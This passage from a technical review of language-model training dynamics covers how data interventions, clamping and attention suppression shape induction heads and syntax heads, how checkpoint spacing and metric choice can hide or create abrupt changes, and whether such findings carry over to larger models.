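Changing the data for longer has a simpler effect. *Patterning* (2026) describes how to choose a change in the training data that should produce a desired change in a model. If the matrix χ contains the susceptibilities, and dμ is the desired change in the measurements of the model, the recommended change in the data is

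dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse for a matrix that may not have one. In a small language model, amplifying induction patterns from the start of training produced earlier and stronger induction heads, while suppressing these patterns prevented the circuit from forming at all. In a second task, two different algorithms for checking whether brackets balance fit the training data equally well. Reweighting the examples that distinguished them changed how often models learned each one.

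So data can determine both which mechanism forms and when. But these interventions began at the start of training, and *Patterning* leaves it to future work to adjust the data as structures emerge. Nobody has yet timed such a change to a stage boundary and compared the result with making the same change at other times.

### Where the influential examples come from

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, worked backwards from an attention head to the training examples that helped it form. They used four models from the public Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million weights, and chose one strong induction head in each. They defined a probe f as the amount the head adds to the score of the correct next token in repeated random text. The influence of a training example z on the head is then

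influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

where L(z) is the loss on the example, and H is an invertible approximation to the Hessian. Both the gradients and H cover only the head's own weights. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should strengthen the head.

Researchers scored every training example from the period in which the head formed, then retrained the models with the highest-scoring examples, about a tenth of the total, either masked or repeated. Masking them delayed or weakened the head's formation, and repeating them sped it up. Masking or repeating random examples had little effect. Previous-token heads responded the same way. Under either treatment, the heads eventually reached similar strength, so the examples mainly affected when the heads formed.

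Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX, database rows and meaningless strings of the same few characters. Repeated pairs and triples of tokens did not explain the whole effect, because control examples with the same repeats helped less. Finding influential examples is a useful way for an interpreter to decide which data to study, and a small model may be enough to find them. Chen, Luo and Pan had a language model extract patterns from the most influential examples for the smallest Pythia model, and then generated artificial text from these patterns. In the largest of the four models, this text raised the induction head's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while text based on the largest model's own influential examples raised it only to 0.521.

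Their results on timing look quite different from those of Lee and colleagues:

- The influential examples were spread evenly over the steps they studied, with no cluster at the jump in the head's score.
- When they replaced the influential examples at steps 1,400 to 1,500 of the smallest model's training with influential ones from earlier or later steps, the substitutes also worked better than random examples.
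- The head continued to develop when they masked a random 95 per cent of the examples in the period.

Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that a model steadily accumulates what it needs, and that the jump comes once it has trained on enough text. Influential examples make the jump come sooner because they contain more of the useful signal.

The two studies mostly test different things. Lee and colleagues changed when the model saw a kind of text. In their replacement experiment, Chen, Luo and Pan changed which training steps the examples came from, but the model always saw them at steps 1,400 to 1,500. Pythia's training text is shuffled, so examples from step 1,000 should be about as useful as examples from step 1,900. The amount of useful text can therefore stay constant during training even if the model's response to it changes.

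The masking result is also weaker evidence against a sensitive period than it may seem. Each step normally uses 1,024 sequences, so masking 95 per cent leaves about 50, with roughly the same mixture of text. The result shows that a head can form from much smaller batches, but not that the model would respond equally well to the same sequences at any other time.

Lee and colleagues' experiment still conflicts with the accumulation account. If a model only had to accumulate enough useful examples, extra ones should help whenever they arrived, but in this experiment the early ones did harm. Chen, Luo and Pan did not test early insertion. In their smallest model, they added the repeated examples at step 900, and the head's score normally began its steep rise at about step 1,200. Relative to that rise, step 900 is about as late as the windows that sped up formation in Lee and colleagues' model.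 Adding the same examples at step 100 would directly test the accumulation account.

In the two larger models, the head's score initially dropped after the researchers added the repeated examples, which may be a hint of interference. They interpret the drop as a sign of faster formation, but they do not show what causes it.

The interventions also affected more than one head. In the smallest model, the other induction heads mostly changed in the same direction as the chosen one. In the largest, some heads became much weaker while others became stronger. Someone who tracks only one head could therefore conclude that an intervention had destroyed a mechanism when it had moved to other heads.

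### Three parts behind one abrupt change

Changing the training data affects many parts of a model at once. To find out which parts make the induction circuit appear so suddenly, Singh and colleagues changed the model's activations instead. Their method, called clamping, supplies the correct result of one part of the computation throughout training, so the model has to learn only the rest. If the model learns the remaining part smoothly, the abruptness must have come from that part's interaction with the one they supplied.

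They applied this to their two-layer image-labelling model, using a single head in the second layer. In this task, the induction head matches the current image to an earlier one and copies the earlier image's label to the output.

| What the researchers supplied | What the model still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
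| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying the label | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer's work and matching | Copying the label | Smoothly |
| Copying the label | The first layer's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's work and copying the label | Matching | Almost smoothly |

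Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: the previous-token operation in the first layer, image matching, and label copying. In earlier explanations, researchers focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

The combination is abrupt because each part learns slowly while the others are weak, as in the toy model with two weights. Singh and colleagues used a version with three vectors in which the loss depends on their product. Fixing two vectors at their correct values removes the plateau, and the third then approaches its correct value smoothly.

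The subcircuits also explained why the jump came later on some datasets. Having more image classes slowed only the learning of matching, while having more possible labels slowed only the learning of copying. Either change delays the drop in the overall loss, so an interpreter could not tell from its timing which subcircuit had caused the delay.

Each subcircuit developed smoothly when Singh and colleagues supplied the others, but this doesn't show that the parts are nearly complete long before the jump in ordinary training. They tested copying in ordinary training by giving each checkpoint a perfect match and measuring the remaining loss. This loss also fell abruptly, though sooner than the loss in a similar test of the rest of the circuit. Checkpoints from before the jump may therefore contain some of the parts, but others may still be too weak to recognise.

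Clamping is hard to use in an open-ended search because the researcher needs to know the computation well enough to supply pieces of it. It also makes the task slightly easier than in ordinary training, and the evidence so far comes from a small artificial task. Clamping is useful for checking an explanation of a jump after an interpreter has proposed one.

### When another strategy replaces syntax

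Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues provide the clearest case of an intervention that changed which strategy a model learned. They trained 12-layer BERT models, and some attention heads came to specialise in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. They scored the models by how often the best head for each relation linked a word to the word it depends on. This score jumped at around step 20,000, as the loss fell steeply. Shortly afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, a test that requires choosing the acceptable sentence from pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

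To test whether the grammatical attention mattered, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (sum of attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the sum includes the strongest attention any head gives in each direction. A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE measures performance on a set of language tasks after further training.

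| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the attention throughout training removed the sudden improvement in grammar. This is much stronger evidence that the attention helped cause the improvement than the order of the two jumps. However, the final BLiMP score fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, and guessing would score 0.5, so the models had other ways to make many of these judgements. Promoting the attention did not improve the score. The attention seems to help up to a point, which may be why differences in it between ordinary models did not predict their grammatical ability.

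Without grammatical attention, the models' loss dropped at about step 6,000, well before the usual jump. Around the same time, the models got better at predicting words from long stretches of context, and only later from shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how close words were to each other. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues infer that these models relied more on the general content of the text than on local grammar. They call this an alternative strategy, although they did not trace it to a circuit.

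The timing of the suppression determined whether the models could return to the usual route. When suppression ended by step 3,000, the jump in grammatical attention came earlier and was larger. Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump, and long enough suppression prevented it. The models did worst when suppression ended around step 6,000, during the alternative strategy's own transition. Models with longer suppression did better, so the length of suppression alone cannot explain the damage. The advantage from brief early suppression was no longer significant after longer training.

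Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the added term, which suppresses attention between them, also makes it harder for the model to use nearby words. This makes the cause of the later improvement less certain, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be something closely associated with grammatical attention rather than the attention itself. But the experiment does show that a change thousands of steps before a jump can determine whether the jump happens.

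### How far before a jump to search

An interpreter looking for what made a structure possible should start before the visible jump, though these experiments do not establish a fixed number of steps. In Lee and colleagues' transformer, extra weight on repeated text began to speed up induction heads about 3,000 to 4,000 steps before they normally formed. In BERT, suppression that continued beyond step 3,000 began to weaken a jump that normally came around step 20,000. Starting at the nearest stage boundary may also be too late, because the induction circuit in Wang and colleagues' small model formed across two stages.

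The BIF might help set the starting point, but its earliest change does not always indicate the structure being studied. In the public checkpoints of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, Lee and colleagues found that the BIF between induction tokens in natural text began to change as early as step 128. They also retrained the model with more frequent checkpoints and used repeated random tokens, which can be predicted only by copying. In that test, the BIF rose just after the induction heads' scores did. The early change in natural text could therefore reflect simpler ways of predicting common phrases.

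A more reliable way to find the starting point is to resume training from several checkpoints before the jump, briefly change the data in the same way in each run, and see in which runs the structure forms differently. Each run needs a control that changes unrelated data by the same amount, and repeating the runs with different data orders would show how much the timing varies by chance. The method requires the original training data and the optimizer's saved state as well as the weights. It also takes much more computation than comparing checkpoints, so it makes most sense once an interpreter has a candidate structure and a way to measure it.

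## How checkpoint spacing and choice of metric hide or create abrupt changes

Researchers can date a change in a model only from its saved checkpoints and what they measure on them. They can save checkpoints of small models as often as they like, but for larger models they usually depend on what the developers released, which may be one checkpoint every thousand steps or less often. Wide gaps between checkpoints can hide a sudden change or make a slow one look sudden, and some metrics make steady progress look like a jump.

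### What can happen between two checkpoints

Suppose checkpoints are D steps apart and a change takes W steps. On average, W/D checkpoints fall within the change. With 20 checkpoints in that span, a researcher can follow the shape of the change and see which components change first. When W is less than D, at most one checkpoint falls within the change, and often none does, so a change that took 900 steps looks much like one that took a single step.

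If checkpoints are D steps apart, researchers can date an instantaneous change only to within D steps. They also can't tell the order of two changes that fall between the same pair of checkpoints. For changes s steps apart, where s is less than D, this happens with probability 1 − s/D. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, changes 300 steps apart have a 70 per cent chance of appearing simultaneous. This matters for interpretation because the order in which structures form is a clue to which of them depend on others.

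Wide gaps between checkpoints can hide a whole stage of training. In the two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues divided into stages, previous-token heads formed mainly between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The LLC fell during a separate stage from step 6,500 to step 8,500, before the induction heads formed. That stage contains about 20 checkpoints if they are saved every 100 steps, but would contain none if they were saved every 5,000. The fall in the LLC would then have been hidden by a larger rise, and the two kinds of head would have seemed to start forming together.

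Checkpoints do not show a change that appears and reverses between them, and repeated reversals can mislead. An oscillation with a period of 900 steps, sampled every 1,000, looks like one with a period of 9,000. Comparing weights instead of behaviour does not solve this. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats the difference between two Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart as an average over all the updates in between. This average is useful for studying the general direction of training, but changes that reversed between the checkpoints cancel out.

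### Induction heads and the public release schedules

Induction heads are a good test of a release schedule because researchers can predict roughly when they will appear. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million weights, varying the number of sequences per batch (B) and the number of tokens per sequence (C). They added six Pythia models, for a total of 35. For each model, they fitted three straight segments to the highest prefix-matching score of any head and took the first corner as the onset. The result was a simple law:

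tokens at onset = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The constant is about 574,000. Doubling the batch size increases the tokens needed by about 55 per cent, but each step uses twice as many tokens, so the onset comes after about 23 per cent fewer steps.

Pythia's batches have 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so B^0.63 is 78.8 and C^0.38 is 18.1, which puts the onset at about 0.82 billion tokens. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, this is near step 390. According to *Pythia* (2023), the developers saved the model at step 0, at every power of two up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) counts 154 checkpoints on this schedule, the last at step 143,000. The predicted onset falls between two consecutive checkpoints, at steps 256 and 512. The developers added the early checkpoints only when they retrained the suite for its second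 release, and without them the first checkpoint would have come after the onset.

The first version of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, had this problem. For batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the law gives an onset at about 1.27 billion tokens, near step 300, but the first checkpoint is at step 1,000, after about 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues therefore left OLMo out of their study, and considered Pythia the only available family with early enough checkpoints.

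The law is less precise than the 0.986 correlation between predicted and observed onsets suggests, because the onsets vary so widely that large individual errors barely reduce the correlation. Aoyama and colleagues trained models from three seeds in each of six settings, and the law's predictions ranged from 37 per cent earlier than a setting's average onset to 34 per cent later. Errors of that size would put Pythia's onset anywhere from about step 290 to step 620, possibly after the checkpoint at 512, but OLMo's would still come well before step 1,000.

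The spacing also limits the support for one of the paper's main conclusions, that model size does not affect the onset. Above 410 million weights, and for most of the range up to 7 billion, the evidence comes entirely from Pythia, whose checkpoints make it hard to distinguish an onset at step 300 from one at step 450, so a modest effect of size could easily go unnoticed.

Checkpoint spacing has not consistently improved in later releases. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules in *Learning to Read Out*. OLMo 2 has checkpoints before step 1,000, but Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000. TinyLlama's checkpoints start at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. Olmo 3 used about 4.2 million tokens per step, so its gap covers about 4.2 billion tokens. If its batches had between 512 and 2,048 sequences, the law would put the onset at 0.9 to 1.3 billion tokens,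 well inside that gap.

Missing checkpoints can change how many phases researchers report. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, measured how strongly models prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books." over "I love book." In Pythia they found three phases: a flat start, a rise that begins before 100 million tokens, and a plateau from somewhere between 1 and 10 billion. In OLMo 2 they found two, with the first merged into the second. But their earliest OLMo 2 checkpoint was at step 1,000, roughly 4 billion tokens into training, and a flat start like Pythia's would have ended long before then. They do note that Olmo 3 has no public checkpoints near the first turning point.

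### Gaps that affected published results

A model release can include early checkpoints and still have too few later on. Lee and colleagues found Pythia's checkpoints too far apart between steps 1,000 and 10,000 to follow in detail how induction heads form, so they retrained the 14-million-parameter model and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. Their run used the same text in a different order and on different hardware, so it shows how a model of this kind develops but not exactly how the public one did.

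In the BERT study, widely spaced checkpoints may have hidden the order of events. Models trained without grammatical attention learned to use long contexts before short ones, while in ordinary BERT, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues saw improvement at all lengths at once. However, ordinary BERT improved later in training, when the researchers were saving checkpoints less often, and they warn that this could explain why the improvements looked simultaneous. They also examined MultiBERTs, a public set of BERT training runs, where grammatical attention had already risen and levelled off within the first 20,000 steps. The checkpoints were too far apart to show when it rose.

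Some methods need dense checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured losses every 20 steps when they used POLCA to group tokens with similar learning curves. They name checkpoint frequency as one of two main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models, and they expect wider gaps to leave less signal for clustering. Wider gaps also make POLCA less accurate, because it estimates each change in loss from the slope at the start of the gap. If w moves from 1 to 0 in one gap, the estimated fall in the loss ½w² is 1, but the true fall is 0.5. With ten equal gaps, the estimate is 0.55. POLCA's correction for curvature would remove the error in this example, but not in a long gap where the curvature changes.

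Researchers should also check that the released files match their labels. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) compared digital fingerprints of Pythia's files and found that the 2.8-billion-parameter model's checkpoints labelled 16,000, 64,000 and 143,000 contain identical weights. Anyone who compared these checkpoints would conclude that nothing changed in the last 89 per cent of training. Comparing fingerprints takes very little work and would catch such errors before researchers reported a false plateau.

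### One change, several dates

Even with perfect checkpoints, researchers can assign very different dates to the same change. Suppose a score follows the S-shaped curve

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 1,000)/300))

where t is the training step. The first corner of a three-segment fit comes at about step 400. The curve bends upwards most sharply at about step 600, which is how Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues define a breakthrough. It reaches half its final height, and is steepest, at step 1,000. A paper that reports an onset at step 400 and another that reports a jump at step 1,000 may therefore agree completely.

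This probably explains some of the disagreement about Pythia. The law's onset is near step 390, whereas Chen, Luo and Pan found a steep rise in one head of the smallest model at about step 1,200. Lee and colleagues' influence measure gives a much longer period for the same model, from about step 128 to a peak around step 30,000, but it may also reflect simpler ways of predicting repeated text.

Differences in definition cannot explain every disagreement. Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model on batches of 100 texts of 1,024 tokens, for which the law predicts an onset near step 1,400. The prefix-matching scores of the model's induction heads rose during the stage that began at step 8,500, about six times as late. The model has 3 million weights and no MLPs, so it is well outside the range of models used to derive the law. The law also has no term for the learning rate, which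 Aoyama and colleagues kept fixed, or for the vocabulary, which they expect to matter. The law is a reasonable guide to when to save checkpoints of a standard transformer, but an unusual one needs a wide margin around the predicted step.

The choice of metric matters as well as the definition of onset. Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law separately to four metrics. For Pythia's settings, their unrounded coefficients give these onsets:

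| Metric | Predicted onset in Pythia |
|---|---|
| Average rank of the correct token in the model's predictions | Step 320 |
| Prefix-matching score | Step 410 |
| A head's direct contribution to the correct token | Step 430 |
| How often the correct token ranks first | Step 450 |

All four fall between steps 256 and 512, where Pythia's public checkpoints are too far apart to show their order. The differences are also smaller than the law's typical errors.

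Metrics based on a model's outputs have a further problem. To score a possible next token v, a transformer multiplies its last hidden state h by a vector of weights w_v. The matrix of these vectors is the readout, and it changes during training too. Between two checkpoints, the token's score changes by

Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

so an improvement can come from the hidden state, the readout or both. He and colleagues give an example from Pythia-1B at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model prefers "is" to "are". When they kept the same hidden state but used the readout from the end of training, the preference reversed. The hidden state already contained useful information about the subject's number, but the model's own readout did not yet express it.

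They found that Pythia's readout reorganises most between about steps 512 and 1,600, a period with only two public checkpoints. They also trained three models with 31 million weights that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the outputs catch up with the hidden states sooner but barely changed the final loss. They ran each model only once, but the result suggests that when an ability appears in the outputs depends partly on an optimizer setting. The prefix-matching score avoids this problem because it uses attention alone. An interpreter who wants to know when a model began to compute something should measure the hidden states or the components, and use the outputs to find when the computation began to affect behaviour.

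### Jumps that come from the metric

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many sudden improvements come from all-or-nothing metrics. They were writing about models of increasing size, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the model gets ten tokens in a row right, and its chance of getting each token right is p. Its score is then p^10, which goes from 0.1 to 2.8 to 35 per cent as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Someone who saw only the score would think the ability appeared late and suddenly.

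Accuracy on a single token has a similar effect. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a model can move the correct token from last to second place among 50,257 tokens without any change in accuracy.

The obvious remedy is to replace the all-or-nothing metric with a continuous one and see whether the jump remains. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this for BERT. They replaced the proportion of correct grammatical links with the amount of attention on the correct word, and replaced accuracy on pairs of sentences with

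p / (p + p′)

where p and p′ are the probabilities the model gives to the acceptable and the unacceptable sentence. Both jumps remained, so thresholds did not create them.

However, a continuous metric can still turn steady growth into an S-shaped curve. For example, suppose an attention head chooses among 100 positions, and the correct position's score is x higher than each of the others before the softmax. Its share of the attention is then e^x / (e^x + 99). Raising x from 0 to 9.2 in four equal steps takes that share from 1 to 9, 50, 91 and 99 per cent. A prefix-matching score can therefore jump while the quantity behind it grows steadily. The ratio of probabilities curves in the same way.

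The jump is still real, because the head's output depends on its attention, so its effect on the model's predictions grows quickly in the middle of the rise. But a researcher who wants to test for a fast change in the weights should also plot x. BERT's loss fell steeply over the same period, which is better evidence that something changed quickly, because the loss is not limited to a range from 0 to 1.

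The time axis can also create a jump. If a quantity grows by the same amount at every step from 1 to 143,000 and is plotted against the logarithm of the step, the first 81 per cent of the axis shows only 10 per cent of the growth, and the curve seems to take off near the end. A quantity that grows steadily in logarithmic time completes half its growth by step 378, so on a linear axis it looks like an early burst.

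A jump is more convincing if it appears on both axes, since neither is the correct one. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also replaced the step number with the size of the weights, their distance from the starting point, and the approximate length of their path. The jumps remained in all three cases, which rules out a change to longer optimizer steps as the explanation.

Smoothing mostly hides abrupt changes. A moving average over 1,000 steps turns an instantaneous jump into a ramp 1,000 steps long. If it uses only past values, it also delays the midpoint by about 500 steps. Averaging several training runs has a similar effect. If three runs jump at steps 18,000, 20,000 and 22,000, their average rises in three smaller jumps spread over 4,000 steps. Plotting each run separately avoids this.

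Smoothing can also make stages appear where none exist. Averaging random noise produces slow waves, and each wave has a flat top and a flat bottom that the plateau rule could wrongly mark as boundaries. A researcher can check for this by applying the same smoothing and rule to a straight line with artificial noise added.

### What better records would cost

The direct remedy is to save more checkpoints. Most analysis needs only the weights, which take 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each. Resuming training properly also requires the optimizer's state. Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight. These averages and a copy of the weight, all stored at four bytes each, bring a checkpoint to 84 gigabytes. For a run of 143,000 steps, the totals are roughly as follows.

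| When to save | Checkpoints | Weights only | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia's schedule | 154 | 2.2 TB | 13 TB |
| Every 100 steps | 1,430 | 20 TB | 120 TB |
| Every 20 steps, as for POLCA | 7,150 | 100 TB | 600 TB |
| Every 10 steps from 200 to 1,200 | 101 | 1.4 TB | 8.5 TB |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, saving the weights every 100 steps would cost about $400 a month, or $2,400 with the optimizer state. Analysis can easily cost more than storage, since an LLC curve can take far more computation than the training run. To reduce that cost, researchers can measure a few of the saved checkpoints first, then measure more between those where something changed.

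A logarithmic schedule covers early training more closely with the same number of checkpoints. If Pythia's developers had spaced 154 checkpoints evenly in logarithmic time from step 10 onwards, each step number would have been about 6.5 per cent higher than the one before. There would be about 11 checkpoints between steps 256 and 512 and another 11 between 1,000 and 2,000, two intervals where the actual release has none. However, the gaps around step 100,000 would be about 6,500 steps, which could hide short changes late in training. Adding a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would limit the gaps to 1,000 steps but roughly double the storage.

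Saving densely around a predicted event takes little storage, as the last row of the table shows. For a model with Pythia's settings, steps 200 to 1,200 would include the onset the law predicts, even allowing for the law's errors, and much of the rise after it. This works only for mechanisms whose timing we can already predict, so it is more useful for studying induction heads than for finding new ones.

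Developers can detect unanticipated changes with fewer resources by logging measurements while the model trains. The losses that Olsson and colleagues recorded at each checkpoint are a good example of what to log, but each of their 10,000 tokens came from a different text, so repeating the measurement at every step would take a lot of computation. Recording the loss at every step on every token of 100 fixed passages, each 100 tokens long, would add only about 0.2 per cent to the computation of a run with Pythia's batch size. Such short passages would miss changes in how the model uses longer contexts. At four bytes per number, the whole record would take 5.7 gigabytes, less than half the size of a single checkpoint.

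Such a log can show when to look but not which components changed. To identify those, developers could save the weights every 50 steps and keep the latest 40 copies, deleting older ones unless the logged loss curves had started to bend. The temporary copies would take up 560 gigabytes and cover the last 2,000 steps. That would often include the period before a visible jump, when earlier interventions had their largest effects.

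Training logs are useful only if they are complete and public. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* lists public logs for Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, but none for the two smallest Pythia models. The log for Pythia-1B starts at step 2,001, after induction heads have begun to form.

The remaining option is to replay part of the training run from a saved state and save every step of the period of interest. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so replaying 1,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model with Pythia's batches takes about 9 × 10^19 operations. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 60 hours, or 0.7 per cent of the GPU time for the original run.

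An exact replay needs the optimizer's state, the original order of the data and the state of the random number generators. It also needs software and hardware that add numbers in the same order, because differences in rounding otherwise build up. Pythia's data order is public, and He and colleagues used it for their own small models. If only the weights are available, researchers can attempt an approximate replay. *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* notes that Adam's running averages, at the settings it considers, cover only tens of steps, so they would soon recover. The model would still follow a slightly different path.

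Researchers can test the replay by comparing its weights with the next saved checkpoint. If they match exactly, the intermediate checkpoints very probably show what happened in the original run. If they don't, the replay is a new run from the same starting point, and researchers should repeat it several times to see how much the timing of the change varies.

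## Do the findings hold in larger models and after pretraining?

The multigram circuit, the best example of a mechanism found with developmental signals, is in a language model with 3 million weights. The models people use are more than a thousand times larger, and developers usually train them further after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Stage detection can help with these models only if they go through similar stages, the detectors work on them, and the stages help researchers find mechanisms. The evidence is strongest for the first of these conditions and weakest for the last.

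| Claim | Best evidence so far | Largest model | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models go through similar stages | Models of many sizes learn simple patterns of words in the same order | 12 billion weights | Strong for early behaviour, moderate for circuits |
| Stage detectors work on larger models | LLC estimates at selected checkpoints | 6.9 billion weights | Affordable, but of unknown accuracy |
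| Detected stages help to find mechanisms | The multigram circuit | 3 million weights | No comparable result in a large model |

### Larger models learn simple patterns in the same order

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared the probabilities that language models give to words with simple statistics of their training text, mainly n-gram probabilities. An n-gram probability is the probability of a word given the n − 1 words before it. For n = 1, this is how common the word is. They tested 1,418 checkpoints, including checkpoints from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and from 18 models that they trained themselves. Six of the 18 were transformers, and the rest used Mamba and RWKV, two architectures without ordinary attention heads.

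Every model's predictions first matched the frequencies of single words most closely, then two-word sequences, then longer ones. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures. Hoogland and colleagues' small language model also learned pairs of tokens in its first stage and longer sequences in its second, so the earliest stages probably aren't limited to tiny transformers.

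An interpreter can learn much less about mechanisms from this result. Mamba and RWKV lack the attention heads that form the usual induction circuit, yet their behaviour developed in almost the same way. An interpreter who knows that a model has started to predict longer sequences therefore still doesn't know which components are responsible. The test also favoured simple statistics, because it used words in single sentences. Word frequency, n-grams and similarity of meaning to the context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in the models' predictions. The test would not have detected an ability that depends on several pages of text.

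Repeated training runs of the same model usually develop similarly. The PolyPythias release provides nine extra runs for each Pythia model from 14 to 410 million weights, and Michaelov and colleagues found that these runs were nearly indistinguishable after the first ten steps. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025), who released the runs, found that abilities generally emerge at similar points but that a few runs differ substantially, according to Barez and colleagues. Larger models rarely have a second public run, so researchers cannot easily tell whether an unusual stage would happen again in another run.

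The timing of stages varies more than their order. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues measured models' preference for correct word forms. In Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion weights, this preference levelled off at about the same point, between 1 and 10 billion tokens. In Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, it levelled off between 10 and 100 billion tokens.

They also measured how closely each word's internal representation resembled its form in the final checkpoint. This similarity levelled off after about 100 billion of Pythia's 300 billion training tokens and about 2 trillion of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion, roughly a third of the way through each run. Similarity to the final checkpoint must peak at the end of any run, so when it levels off may partly reflect how long the developers chose to train.

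### The same algorithm in different heads

Evidence about circuits comes from somewhat smaller models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They estimated the importance of every connection between components, then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task.

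They studied one of their four tasks, indirect object identification, in the most detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". By the end of training, the models did this in three steps:

1. Induction heads and heads that attend to repeated words detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Heads in later layers use this information to direct attention away from "John".
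3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

The relevant heads appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. However, all the Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, which could explain much of this agreement. Larger models also did not always learn faster. The models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned the task about as slowly as the one with 160 million.

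After the circuit formed, individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-weight model, head 4:6 became a name-mover at about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 5:9 continued sequences, such as following "Thursday" with "Friday", for most of training. It lost this function near the end, just as head 11:0 became better at it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout.

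To test whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues removed the heads responsible for each step and compared the damage with that from removing everything that could have supplied the same information. Removing the heads generally did more than 50 per cent as much damage, and more than 70 per cent for the last step, with no large shift when heads changed function. They had identified the three steps at the end of training, so the test shows that this algorithm remained important, but it could not identify a second algorithm working alongside it.

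An explanation of an algorithm is therefore likely to stay valid longer than a list of the heads that carry it out. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, found the same problem with induction heads. The study covers three models that use about a billion weights per token: Pythia-1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion weights in total. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position.

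About two thirds of the final induction heads met this test within the first 2 per cent of training. But so did other heads that later lost the pattern, and some final heads appeared much later. Of all the heads in the set either at formation or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from over 150 times the typical attention to 3 times or less. In OLMo, heads joined the set but none left.

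The final sets contained only three or four heads, so one head close to the threshold could change the overlap considerably. But the scores of the two OLMoE heads fell much too far for the threshold to explain the change. A researcher who chose heads from the stage when induction first appeared would have studied two that no longer performed induction in the finished model.

A head can also remain useful after it stops showing the attention pattern of an induction head. Xu removed groups of heads that had lost the pattern. Some had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text, and these no longer contributed to induction. Others had started attending to earlier copies of the current token, and the model still relied on them to complete repeated sequences.

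The evidence is mixed on whether heads change function less often in larger models. Chen, Luo and Pan found that heads in a Pythia model with 14 million weights kept their functions throughout training. But Tigges and colleagues found that circuits usually changed less between checkpoints in larger models than in smaller ones. Part of this difference may be due to circuit size, since larger models had larger circuits, and replacing one member of a larger circuit changes the overlap between checkpoints less.

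### Induction heads that become something else

Some induction heads later acquire a function that matters more for learning from examples in a prompt. Suppose a prompt contains ten pairs of opposites, followed by a new word. Certain heads produce a representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations can make the model give opposites even without useful examples.

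In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified these function-vector heads with an intervention. They recorded each head's average output on correct prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, inserted the recorded output, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

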